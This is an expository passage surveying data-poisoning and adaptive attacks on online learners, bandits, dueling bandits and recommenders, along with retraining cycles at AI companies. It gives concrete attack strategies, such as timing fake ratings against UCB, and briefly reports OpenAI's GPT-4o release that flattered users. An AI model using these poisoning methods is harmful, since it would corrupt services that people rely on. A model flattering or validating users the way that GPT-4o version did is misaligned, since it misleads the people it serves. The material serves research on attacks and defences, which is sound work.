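The greedy method comes from *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017). At each step, the teacher weighs an example's usefulness (how well the resulting update points towards the target) against its difficulty (how large that update is). It tends to start with easy examples and move on to harder ones. Liu and colleagues prove that, for several kinds of learner, including logistic regression, getting ten times closer to the target takes at most a fixed number of further examples, provided the teacher can construct suitable ones. The constant-step average behaves in the same way, taking about 230 updates to get ten times closer.

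This guarantee is compatible with the poor greedy results above, because the fixed number can be large. Liu and colleagues also let the teacher supply any number as the answer when the learner predicts a number, while Lessard and colleagues cap the answer, as a five-star scale would. The cap makes large weights very slow to build. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their teachers are not necessarily optimal, since checking every possible sequence is infeasible.

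A helpful teacher and an attacker can use the same method. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a teacher training a small model to copy a larger one and an attacker misleading a recommender with fake clicks while watching how it responds. A music service that learns a new listener's taste from a few well-chosen questions is easy to teach, so someone else with the same access could also teach it something false.

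Teachers with less access can still be fast. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) studies a teacher who cannot see the learner's parameters and must query it. In most of the cases considered, the total number of examples and queries still grows slowly with the required precision. In *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the teacher receives random items and chooses only their labels, but can still achieve this kind of fast convergence. This teacher is closer to a fake listener, who answers whatever comparison the service offers, although a listener can only answer A or B.

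### From updates to hours and weeks

If the music service updates after every pick and a fake listener makes one every ten seconds, the 113 comparisons needed to move the score from 2 to −2 take about 19 minutes. Batching slows this down. If the service averages the corrections from 1,000 comparisons before taking one step with η = 0.1, moving the score from 2 to 0 takes 29 batches, or 29,000 comparisons, even if every comparison is fake.

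Companies that retrain language models on user behaviour do so in batches, on widely differing schedules. Cursor's autocomplete model and its coding agent, Composer, are at the fast end, and a Composer cycle takes only hours. Jackson and colleagues contrast the autocomplete model with the models of most other providers, which they say release new ones only every few months. Each Composer cycle uses billions of tokens of user interactions because, they explain, the feedback is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. The new version must then pass a set of evaluations before release. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, and Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still describes releasing improved versions several times a day.

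Each week, TikTok retrains a model that rewrites search queries, using the videos that people clicked or ignored in a week of search sessions (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *CoRe*). TikTok releases the new version only if it passes an automated check. Over five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed, and the previous version stayed in use after each rejection. In a pilot, the check also caught the model drifting towards longer and longer rewrites, which the check's reward-based measures alone would have counted as an improvement.

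Meta's chatbot characters change more slowly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. Meta tested each publicly deployed version on users for seven days. Trained annotators provide the main reward signal, while predictions of whether users will continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up only help select training examples. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, which limits what an attacker could do with one popular character. ChatGPT changed more slowly still. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

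To compare these schedules, suppose each new version moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the behaviour best supported by current data. Seven versions then cover just over half the original distance.

| System | Time between versions | Time for seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor autocomplete | 1.5 to 2 hours | 11 to 14 hours |
| Composer | 5 hours at the fastest | 35 hours |
| TikTok query rewriter | 1 week | 7 weeks |
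| Meta chatbot characters | About 6 weeks | 9 to 10 months |
| GPT-4o, 2024 to 2025 | About 10 weeks | About 17 months |

The tenth is an assumption, and the real figure surely differs between systems. A company that rarely retrains its model may also move it further each time. The table estimates how long a model takes to adjust to its data, but an attacker who controls a small share of that data would only slightly change where the model settles.

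Developers have a reason to shorten these cycles. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that language models trained on human choices improve more when developers update them more often during data collection. Retraining from scratch each time soon becomes too expensive, so the paper proposes updating the existing model as choices arrive. This would remove some of the delay that now slows an attacker.

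Review adds delay too, but it does not always stop a bad update. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. No attacker was involved, but the company thinks a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

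### After the attack stops

If no new data arrive and the learner has no built-in decay, the score stays where the attacker left it. Honest data gradually reverse the effect, at a speed that again depends on the step size. Suppose an attack has moved both averaging learners halfway to a false value. To reduce the remaining error to a tenth of the gap between the true and false values, the constant-step learner needs about 160 honest ratings, while the running average, which was also slow to corrupt, needs 8,000.

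The Bradley–Terry score recovers quickly at first, for the same reason it fell quickly. If the attacker leaves it at −2 and honest listeners go back to picking A 88% of the time, it returns to 0 after about 35 picks on average. It then takes about 170 more picks to reach 1.8, close to its original value.

Retrained models can behave like either kind of average. TikTok starts each weekly run from the last version it deployed, so the influence of one week's bad data stays in the model's parameters until later training removes it. The periodic method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* starts again from the original model but trains on all the data collected so far. Any fake choices stay in the data set, and their influence shrinks only as honest choices accumulate.

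Recovery may also stall because the false belief keeps the learner from collecting the data that would correct it. The bandit learner that Zhu describes updates its estimate only for the option it has just chosen. If an attacker makes option A look bad, the learner will seldom choose A and so will seldom update its estimate of A. Its selection rule adds a bonus for rarely tried options, so it does return to A eventually, but the bonus grows slowly.

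A company can avoid the wait by restoring an earlier version. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. A rollback works only if someone notices the change and has a version from before it began. It also discards whatever the model has learned from honest users since that version was saved. If the fake data are still in the training logs, the next training run can bring the effect back.

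## What does an attacker gain by watching the learner and adapting?

When honest users also send data, an attacker cannot plan every input in advance, because it does not know what state the learner will be in when the next fake item arrives. An attacker that watches the learner can adjust each input to the learner's current state, and can save effort when honest data happen to help.

Suppose the music service has η = 0.5 and a score of 0, one honest pick is about to arrive, and an attacker wants the score below zero soon afterwards. If the honest pick is A, the score rises to 0.25, and one fake pick of B brings it down to −0.03. If the honest pick is B, the score falls to −0.25 without a fake pick. A static attacker has to schedule the fake pick before seeing the honest one, while an adaptive attacker sends it only after an A. On average, adapting saves 12% of the fake picks if the listener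 picks A 88% of the time, and half of them if the listener is indifferent.

### Plan, act, observe, plan again

Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker alters each item as it arrives, describe the attack as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in sequence when chance affects what happens next. The attacker sees the learner's current model and the honest item that has just arrived. It passes on an altered item, the update rule produces the next model, and chance produces the next honest item. Each step costs the attacker

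λ × (distance of the model from the target) + (size of the alteration)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about distance. A discount factor γ makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of the same cost now. The attacker wants a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation, with the lowest expected total.

The attacker cannot calculate the best policy, because the expected total depends on the distribution of honest data, which it does not know. Zhang and colleagues therefore use *model predictive control*. The attacker estimates the distribution from the items it has seen so far, simulates a possible future stream, and searches for the best alterations to the next h items, but applies only the first. It then observes the next honest item, updates its estimate and plans again, so it can revise the rest of the plan if its earlier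 estimate was wrong.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error on simulated streams. Once trained, the network outputs an alteration for any situation without further planning.

In their clustering experiment, the learner looks for the centres of two groups of numbers. The honest numbers come equally from two bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's two centres start at −2 and 2, and each new number pulls both towards it, the nearer one more strongly, with η = 0.01. Honest data alone would draw the centres inwards to about −1 and 1. The attacker wants them to move outwards, to −3 and 3. With λ = 10, a look-ahead of 100 items and a run of 500, the discounted costs were:

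| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimises the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Full knowledge of the future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker altered each number only slightly and never got the centres near their targets. Both planning methods made large alterations early, which moved the centres quickly, and then needed only small ones to hold them in place. Their results were within 1% of those of the attacker who knew the future data. In this experiment, the attacker therefore needed to plan ahead to do well, but knowing the future data would have helped very little.

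Ten tests on real data gave similar results. Five used logistic regression and five used clustering, on data such as banknote measurements, breast-cancer records and handwritten digits. Each run lasted 300 items, and the planning methods had 1,000 honest items to study beforehand. Model predictive control matched the attacker with full knowledge in all seven tests where it could look 80 items ahead. In the other three, limits on computing time cut the look-ahead to 20 items. There it behaved partly like the greedy attacker, and reinforcement learning did better. In all ten tests, the greedy attacker did barely better than no attack.

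The planner could use up to 24 hours of processor time on a desktop computer for 300 items, or nearly five minutes per item. A busy service would receive many votes in that time, so an attacker there would need a faster planner or a policy trained in advance.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what the attacker loses by not knowing the honest distribution. Let Δ be the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, and c the highest possible cost of one step. The attacker's expected cost then exceeds the best achievable by at most

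γcΔ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, this limit is 9,900cΔ. No attack can have a total cost above 100c, so the limit is uninformative until Δ falls below about 0.01. If the honest data consist of 100 distinct items, the finite-sample version becomes informative (at 95% confidence) only after about 1.4 million observations. The planners came close to the best possible result with a tiny fraction of that number. The proof shows that the attacker's handicap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, but it greatly overstates the handicap in practice.

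### A critical attack strength

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied where a learner settles if the attack never stops. Their basic learner, the "student", predicts a number as a weighted sum of an item's features. A "teacher" with fixed weights supplies the honest answers, and the attacker has target weights of its own. The attacker leaves the items alone and replaces each honest answer y with

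(1 − a)y + ay*

where y* is the answer that the target weights would give. With a = 0 the answer is honest, and with a = 1 it is exactly the target's.

When the learner averages over very large batches, a constant a makes it settle a fraction a of the way from the honest weights to the target weights. The attacker's cost per step is then proportional to

Ca² + (1 − a)²

The first part is the price of altering answers and the second is the remaining distance from the target. C is the *cost of action*: a high C describes an attacker who is reluctant to alter much, perhaps for fear of detection. The total is lowest when Ca = 1 − a, which gives

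a = 1/(1 + C)

An attacker with C = 3 takes the learner a quarter of the way, and one with C = 1 takes it halfway.

Suppose the learner sorts items into two classes by the sign of its prediction, and the attacker wants to reverse every label. The target weights are the honest weights with their signs changed, so the learner settles at (1 − 2a) times the honest weights. As C falls from 1.05 to 0.95, this factor only moves from 0.02 to −0.03, but the learner goes from classifying every item correctly to getting every item wrong.

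A service that shows people only its top recommendation could fail in the same way, with little visible change until the order flips. But the learner's predictions are close to zero near the threshold, so a service that monitored them could notice a steady loss of confidence well before the flip. The threshold of 1 also depends on the target. If the attacker aims for reversed weights twice as large as the honest ones, the learner's answers flip once it has moved a third of the way to that target, which happens at C = 2.

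If the attacker can alter only a fraction ρ of each large batch, Margiotta and colleagues find that the learner settles

1/(1 + C/ρ)

of the way to the target. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.1 this is 1/11, or about 9%, compared with 50% for full control. Under label reversal, the learner would keep 82% of its honest weights and go on classifying correctly. The formula seems to suggest that an attacker with a tenth of the data could still reverse every label if C were below 0.1. But to pull the average halfway, it would need a = 5 on the answers it controls, which means answers nine times as strong as the honest ones and opposite in sign. A service that accepts only ordinary votes or stars rules this out. If a cannot exceed 1, control of a tenth of the answers moves the learner at most a tenth of the way.

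### Why small batches help the attacker

So far the attacker could have fixed a in advance. It does better if it looks at each item first, because some items move the weights towards the target much more than others. Margiotta and colleagues analyse an attacker that chooses a afresh for each batch, using the items in it and the learner's current weights. For normally distributed features and batches of P items, the learner settles on average

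1/(1 + C × P/(P + 2))

of the way to the target. With C = 1 this gives:

| Items per batch | Distance moved towards the target | Average alteration a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.45 |
| Very many | 50% | 0.50 |

When the learner takes one item at a time, an attacker who adapts can move it further than a constant attack would, while altering the answers less. The attacker makes large changes where they have the most effect and leaves other answers almost alone. This advantage shrinks as batches grow, because the attacker must choose a single setting to suit the average item in the batch. For C = 1, one item at a time and a small step size, the formulas imply that the adaptive attack has half the running cost of the best constant attack.

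Larger batches therefore protect the learner only if the attacker must treat every item in a batch the same way. When Margiotta and colleagues let the attacker set the value of a separately for each item, the learner again settled 75% of the way, whatever the batch size. People who run fake accounts choose each answer separately, so batching alone would not remove this advantage.

The team then tested image classifiers. Logistic regression and a small neural network learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and the final layers of two larger networks learned to tell cats from dogs. In every case accuracy collapsed once C fell below a critical value. Small batches made the learner more vulnerable. They also made the collapse gradual, because random variation moved the learner back and forth across the threshold. None of the learners had a defence, and the attacker could see their parameters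 and simulate their updates.

### Why greedy attacks failed in one study and succeeded in the other

Zhang and colleagues found greedy attacks nearly useless, but Margiotta and colleagues report that their attack, which they also call greedy, did almost as well as an attacker with full knowledge of the future. The results differ mostly because the two greedy rules give different weight to the learner's next state.

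The simple average from earlier, m ← m + η(u − m), is enough to show this. Let the honest ratings be 0 and the target 1, and let the attacker add a to every rating at a cost of a². Being away from the target costs 10(m − 1)² per step, and η = 0.01. A greedy attacker minimises

a² + W × 10(next m − 1)²

where W is the weight on the next state. Once the average has settled, m equals a, and the best choice satisfies a = 0.1W(1 − a). With W = 1, the average settles at 0.09. With W = 100, it settles at 0.91, which is also the best long-run result that any plan could achieve.

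The right weight is 100 because an altered rating's effect on the average fades by only 1% per step, so its effects on all later states add up to 100 times its effect on the next one. An attacker with W = 1 counts the full penalty for each alteration but only 1% of its benefit. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker does this in the clustering experiment, where it counts the next state once. In their logistic-regression tests, the formula the attacker minimises uses the model as it stood before the update, so minimising it for the current step alone gives the attacker no reason to alter anything.

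Margiotta and colleagues instead set the weight for their linear learner to D/η, where D is the number of features and D/η is the number of steps over which the learner forgets. For other learners, they chose the weight by simulation. Their attacker looks one step ahead, but the weight already includes most of what a planner would compute about the future.

The two papers also score attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues add up discounted costs over 300 or 500 steps, starting away from the target, so early movement matters most. Margiotta and colleagues run 100,000 batches and average the last 1,000, and they acknowledge that they do not cover attacks with a deadline. A weight that suits one aim can be wrong for the other. In the averaging example, the rule with W = 100 begins by adding about 9 to each rating, while the plan with the lowest total cost over a long attack begins by adding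 about 3. An attacker who must change a ranking by a deadline therefore has reason to plan ahead, while one who wants to maintain a false belief for months can manage with a one-step rule and a well-chosen weight.

### Learners that choose their own questions

Watching the learner helps an attacker more when the learner decides what to ask, as a bandit learner does by choosing which option to try. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between the learner and its rewards. The attacker sees which option the learner chose and the reward it earned, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose one inferior target option almost always.

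Jun and colleagues' attacker lowers the rewards of the options other than the target. Once those options look worse than the target, a good learner tries them less and less often, so the attacker rarely has to act. If the attacker raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to act in nearly every round, because a successful attack makes the learner choose the target that often.

One of the two attacked algorithms usually chooses the option with the best average so far, but sometimes tries an option at random. In the simulation, the chance of a random try in round t is 1/t. This produces about eight random tries over 10,000 rounds, and only two or three more over 100,000. The number of random tries grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and so does the total amount of tampering the attack requires. With two options, the learner chose the inferior one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds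 under attack, compared with 6 without the attack.

The other algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. It chose the inferior option in 156 of ten million rounds without an attack, and in all but 2 under attack.

Watching the learner helps the attacker because it does not know how good each option really is. If it deducted a fixed amount from every non-target reward, the attack would fail whenever that amount was smaller than the largest true gap between a rival and the target, and would deduct more than necessary if the amount was much larger. Jun and colleagues' attacker instead uses the average rewards so far to deduct just enough to keep each rival safely below the target. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduces the total manipulation needed against UCB to the order of √(log T), where T is the number of rounds, and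 proves the first lower limit on it. Squaring the number of rounds raises √(log T) by only about 41%. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) achieves a logarithmic amount of manipulation by changing which option the learner's choice selects rather than the rewards.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares an attacker who sees the learner's choice before altering the reward with one who must alter the rewards first. When the learner knows the attacker's budget and defends itself as well as possible, the attacker who sees the choice can still cause about K times as much loss, where K is the number of options. When the learner does not know the budget, this attacker can ruin one of the paper's robust algorithms by altering rewards by a total of about √T, where T is the number of rounds. The attacker who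 commits in advance needs a total proportional to T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, those totals are roughly a thousand and a million. The attacker who cannot see the choice has to spoil the best option's reward in every round in case the learner picks it. The learner can also protect itself against that attacker by choosing at random, which does not help against an attacker who sees the choice.

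Few outsiders could intercept every reward. Fake accounts can only add ratings, and only ones the service would accept. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this weaker attacker. The attacker waits until UCB has tried a rival option often enough that its bonus for being rarely tried is small. Then the attacker adds enough of the lowest permitted ratings to pull the rival's average well below the target's. The bonus recovers so slowly that the learner is unlikely to return to the rival before the run ends.

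The test used ten films with binary ratings from the MovieLens data set, and the attacker tried to promote the least popular one. Across one million records, the learner chose that film 99.68% of the time. Most of the remaining 0.32% came from the waiting period, when the attacker let the learner try each of the other nine films 346 times. When the attacker inserted the same fake ratings at random times, the learner chose that film 0.02% of the time. An attacker limited to batches of ten ratings per film, with pauses between batches, also reached 99.68%.

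The result depends on the learner receiving honest ratings only for films it has chosen. On many services, people also rate films they found on their own. Zeng and colleagues note that a steady flow of such ratings would dilute the fake ones, so the attacker might need a number of fakes proportional to T.

An attacker can sometimes succeed without watching the learner if it can write to the learner's records before the learner starts. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) constructs such an attack on UCB. The planted ratings widen the gap between the target's average and its rivals' averages, and each rival gets enough of them that its exploration bonus starts out small. The attack aims to make the learner choose the target in every later round.

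Adapting can help an attacker much more when each of the learner's choices also affects the situation it faces next, as in reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared attacks on learners that move along a chain of 3 to 12 situations. The effort required grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain for the best non-adaptive attack it found, but only linearly for the adaptive attacks.

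### When the learner asks for comparisons

A *dueling bandit* chooses two options and learns only which one the user prefers, as the music service does. An attacker who sees the pair and the answer can decide whether flipping the answer is worthwhile. Suppose listeners pick A over B 88% of the time and the attacker wants to promote B. If it flips answers at random, 12% of its flips change a pick of B to a pick of A. Each random flip therefore removes 0.76 votes for A on average, while a flip aimed only at picks of A removes a full vote. If listeners pick A only 51% of the time, a random flip removes only 0.02 votes on average, so a targeted flip is fifty times as effective.

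*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) tests its learner against both kinds of attacker, as well as one that flips the earliest answers and one that makes a chosen option win every comparison. It also gives a lower limit on the damage. If each option has d features and the attacker can flip C answers, the worst-case loss of any learner grows at least in proportion to

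d√T + dC

Here C is a number of flips, whereas in Margiotta and colleagues' work it is the cost of action. The d√T term is the loss from learning when the answers are honest. The dC term means that each flip can do damage in proportion to the number of features, even against the best possible defence.

An attacker can also do harm by delaying answers. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) adds a term for delayed feedback to the lower limit. An attacker with a total delay budget of Λ can withhold all answers for a number of rounds proportional to √Λ, during which the learner keeps choosing pairs without learning anything from them. The square root arises because the delays add up. For example, holding back 100 consecutive answers until the last is due takes a total delay of about 5,000 rounds.

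*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) shows a trade-off for a simple dueling learner that adjusts its choice a little after each comparison. Settings that make the learner tolerate more corruption in the answers also make it less efficient when every answer is honest.

### When the update rule is hidden

Most of these attackers know how the learner updates, but one that doesn't can find out by experimenting. Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker uses only examples of how the learner responds to data, not the formula for the update rule. Margiotta and colleagues found that this kind of attack needs longer data streams and more computation than their greedy one, because the attacker has to discover how the learner behaves.

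*Learning to Attack* (2026) applies the idea to bandits that use a description of each user. The attacker watches the victim's choices, uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning to infer which rewards the victim has learned to expect, and then alters the descriptions. It also learns to adjust its priorities to each victim, and it concentrated on damage against standard algorithms but put more effort into avoiding detection against robust ones. In a test on Yelp data against one of the robust algorithms, random alterations had only about 20% of the effect of the calculated ones.

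Some attacks work without a model of the learner. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one that penalises the learner whenever it takes an action other than the target, and otherwise does nothing. The attack relies only on the learner trying to earn reward. In the paper's experiments, learners gradually came to treat actions close to the target as the best ones.

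Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, carry this furthest. Here the learner is the adversary. It wants to disrupt an aircraft's controls but must learn from data how the aircraft responds. The defender knows the aircraft's dynamics and the adversary's goal, but not the adversary's learning algorithm. While the adversary collects data, the defender adds its own feedback, which makes the aircraft behave like a different one. Any algorithm that correctly finds the best attack for the data it receives will then find the same wrong attack.

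In their one-variable example, a disturbance x fades according to dx/dt = −x + u, where u is the adversary's input. The adversary follows the rule u = Kx and looks for the K that maximizes the total of x² − 0.5u² over time. On the real system this total has no upper limit, and an adversary who learned the truth could make the system unstable. To make the adversary learn K = 0.2 instead, the defender adds feedback of −4.1x during the learning period, so that the disturbance seems to fade 5.1 times as fast as it really does. The best K for the system the adversary observes is exactly 0.2. When the defender removes the feedback and the adversary attacks with K = 0.2, the disturbance still fades, at a rate of 0.8 instead of 1.

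In simulations of an aircraft, two published learning algorithms both converged to the wrong attack the defender had predicted. The benefit of the deception depended on how heavily the adversary penalised its own inputs. At one setting the deception cut the disturbance by about two-thirds, but at a higher penalty it cut it by only 4%. At a low penalty, the deception prevented the attack from making the aircraft unstable. Fotiadis and colleagues point out that an attacker could also deceive a defender who is learning to control a system, and that the mathematics is then easier.

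The deceiver in this work knows the system exactly and shapes all the data that the learner sees. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers a weaker attacker, which can only alter a finished recording of the system's behaviour and knows neither the system nor how the engineers will design their controller. It therefore looks for alterations that would destabilise the system under any controller that meets one general assumption.

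A preference learner with honest users gives an attacker less control than either setting, but hiding its update rule may still do little to protect it. In the music service, an attacker can hold the learned probability at the same level whatever the value of η, as long as η is small. The attacker needs η only to predict how long this will take or to time a burst of picks. If the service displays its score, the attacker can work out η from one fake pick. When a pick of B lowers the score from 2 to 1.912, the drop of 0.088 divided by the predicted probability of 0.88 gives η = 0.1.

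## How far can chosen ratings steer a recommender's picture of its users?

The music service has so far compared two songs at a time or scored songs by features listed in advance. A large recommender has to predict how each user would rate thousands of items they have never tried, and it does so by finding patterns in everyone's ratings. One person's ratings can therefore change both their own recommendations and those of strangers. Researchers often treat influence over one's own recommendations as a freedom worth protecting and influence over other people's as an attack, although both depend on how the same model responds to ratings.

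### Users and items as vectors

*Matrix factorisation* gives every user a vector p and every item a vector q, each a list of d numbers, and predicts a rating as q·p. Nobody decides what the d coordinates mean. Training looks for vectors that reproduce the ratings the service already has. When a user rates another item, the service can leave the item vectors alone and move only the user's:

p ← p + η(r − q·p)q

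where r is the new rating. Lessard and colleagues' learner followed the same rule, with its weights in place of the user's vector, so a user who rates items strategically has much the same problem as their teacher.

In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) asked which items users could bring into their own recommendations. In their version, the service refits the user's vector p to all of that user's ratings at once, so p is a linear function of the ratings. Each rating the user can change moves p along a fixed line, and the ratings the user can't change determine where p starts.

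A service that shows only its top prediction picks the unseen item with the largest q·p, which is the item farthest in the direction of p. If we plot the items as points and draw the smallest convex shape that contains them all, only an item at a corner can be the farthest in some direction. An item in the interior, like the song of middle tempo in the earlier example, therefore never comes first for any user.

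Whether a given user can reach a corner item depends on which ratings that user controls. Dean and colleagues prove that the user can reach every corner item if the vectors of the items they can rate span all d dimensions and the ratings can take any value. Spanning them takes at least 16 ratings in a model with 16 dimensions and at least 512 in a model with 512. Real rating scales stop at five stars, so the proof overstates what users can do.

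The team audited models trained on MovieLens 10M, which has about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. For each film, they placed an imaginary user at the film's own vector and checked whether the film appeared among that user's top recommendations. This test is fast but misses some reachable films, so it gives a lower bound on the share of reachable films. With 16 dimensions, about 60% of the films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99% passed even for the shortest recommendation lists. Films that failed tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings.

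Dean and colleagues examined 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films. When users could edit their past ratings, models with more dimensions made more films reachable for people with long histories. When users could only rate five new films, models with fewer dimensions gave them more choice, because five ratings control a larger part of a 16-dimensional space than of a 512-dimensional one. Users also had slightly more choice when those five films were random than when they were the ones the model expected them to like.

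### The highest probability of a recommendation

Many recommenders pick items partly at random, so a user can make a recommendation more likely without making it certain. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, define the *maximum reachability* of item i for user u as

ρ*(u, i) = the highest probability, over all permitted rating changes, that the service recommends i to u

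They assume *soft-max* selection, in which an item with score s_i has probability

P(i) = e^(βs_i) / Σ_j e^(βs_j)

The setting β controls how randomly the recommender picks items. At β = 0 every item is equally likely to be picked, and at a very high β the top-scoring item almost always is. Each score is also assumed to be *affine* in the ratings the user can change, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of those ratings. Matrix factorisation satisfies this when only the user's vector changes.

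Under these assumptions a computer can find ρ* reliably. Maximising P(i) is the same as minimising its negative logarithm:

log Σ_j e^(βs_j) − βs_i

The first term is a smoothed maximum and is convex in the scores. If the scores are affine functions of the ratings, it is also convex in the ratings, and subtracting the affine term βs_i preserves convexity. If the user can choose any rating between 1 and 5, the permitted set is convex too, so the inner and outer bounds on what the user can achieve coincide. If the service accepts only whole stars, the answer is still a valid upper limit.

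Suppose a listener has the vector (2, 1), and songs X, Y and Z have the vectors (2, 0), (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 2). Their predicted ratings are 4, 2.7 and 2. The listener can rate one other song, whose vector is (0, 2) and whose predicted rating is 2. With η = 0.2, a rating of r moves the listener's vector to (2, 1 + 0.4(r − 2)). X's predicted rating stays at 4 whatever r is, while Y's and Z's rise with r.

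| Song | Chance before, β = 1 | Highest chance, β = 1 | Chance before, β = 10 | Highest chance, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 71% | 80% (r = 1) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% (r = 1) |
| Y | 19% | 25% (r = 4.25) | 0.0002% | 0.9% (r = 4.47) |
| Z | 10% | 45% (r = 5) | under 0.000001% | 98% (r = 5) |

A five-star rating is best for promoting Z but slightly too high for promoting Y, because Z gains faster than Y once the rating passes about 4.25. Y's chance of being recommended depends on randomness, because either X or Z scores higher than Y at every rating. Curmei and colleagues prove the general pattern: as β grows, ρ* approaches 1 for items that the user can bring to the top and 0 for the rest.

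They also show that a designer can make every item reachable without changing any prediction. The designer adds one coordinate to every vector, sets it to 0 for all users so that it adds nothing to the predictions, and chooses it for each item so that all the item vectors have the same length. In the example, X and Z get 0 and Y gets about 1.54. The items now lie on a sphere, where every point is a corner, so a user who can give ratings of any size to at least d + 1 suitably varied items can bring any item to the top. Anyone who took over that user's account could do the same.

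Curmei and colleagues audited three data sets: MovieLens 1M (6,040 users and 3,706 films), a sample from the music site LastFM (13,698 listeners and 20,109 artists) and Microsoft news (50,000 readers and 247 subcategories). They tested 64-dimensional matrix factorisation on all three. On the films, they also tested a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a rating from the same user's ratings of similar films.

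On average, users had more influence with matrix factorisation than with the neighbour model. In the neighbour model, editing past ratings worked better than rating the next few recommended films, which had little effect because those films resembled one another and their ratings affected only similar films.

The audit also tested whether users could overcome a recommender's bias towards popular films. With β = 2, the rank correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of recommendation was 0.87 for matrix factorisation and 0.95 for the neighbour model. Curmei and colleagues then calculated each film's chance if every user chose ten ratings to promote it as much as possible. The correlation fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but was still 0.94 for the neighbour model, where low-rated films remained at a disadvantage whatever ratings users chose.

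These figures are upper limits for a single round of ratings. They apply to users who know the model's internal vectors and choose the best possible ratings, so they don't measure what ordinary people achieve.

### Influence over other people's recommendations

Dean, Curmei and their colleagues consider high reachability good because it lets people change what they see. But if other users can change it too, a person has less control over their own recommendations. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measure both kinds of influence by asking what the service would have recommended to a person if that person or other users had given different ratings.

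The reachability measures cover several rounds. In the forward-looking version, the service chooses each of the next k items and the user rates them however they like. The measure is the highest probability that the service then recommends a particular target item. In the backward-looking version, the user changes the ratings of the last k items they saw.

*Instability* measures how much a second user could change the first user's recommendations by choosing ratings in the same way. In the experiments it is 0 if the first user's recommendation probabilities stay the same, and 1 if none of the items that could be recommended before can be recommended afterwards. To make the calculation manageable for matrix factorisation, Sharma and colleagues assume that a user's ratings change only that user's own vector and the item vectors, and that other people's ratings affect the user only through the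 item vectors.

On MovieLens 1M, changing ratings over five rounds instead of one increased users' influence over both their own recommendations and each other's. Matrix factorisation gave users more influence over their own recommendations than a recurrent neural network did, but it also made those recommendations easier for other users to influence. Most pairs of users had an instability close to 0 or 1. An auditor who could only query the matrix-factorisation model found ratings as disruptive as those calculated with full access to it.

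The paper concludes that more randomness increased users' influence over their own recommendations, but the measured gains were larger with less randomness. At the less random setting, β = 5, some users could multiply an item's chance of being recommended by around 1,000. At β = 0.8, most users could raise it only slightly, and the best gains were around tenfold.

The answer depends partly on whether influence means the final probability or its ratio to the starting probability. In the three-song example, raising β from 1 to 10 cuts the highest chance of hearing Y from 25% to 0.9%. But the listener's rating now multiplies Y's chance by about 4,000 instead of 1.3, because that chance starts much lower at β = 10. A listener who wants to hear Y is better off with the more random recommendations at β = 1, even though the ratio is smaller there.

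The evidence is clearer for other users' influence, which rose on average with more randomness. Suppose other users' ratings raise our listener's predicted rating for Y from 2.7 to 3.2. With β = 1, Y's chance rises from 19% to 28%. With β = 10, it stays below 0.1% because X is far ahead. If they raise the prediction to 4.2, Y overtakes X, and its chance rises to 88% with β = 10, compared with 52% with β = 1. Low randomness (high β) therefore protects the listener only until Y overtakes X, which fits the finding that most pairs were near one extreme or the other.

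### Fake profiles

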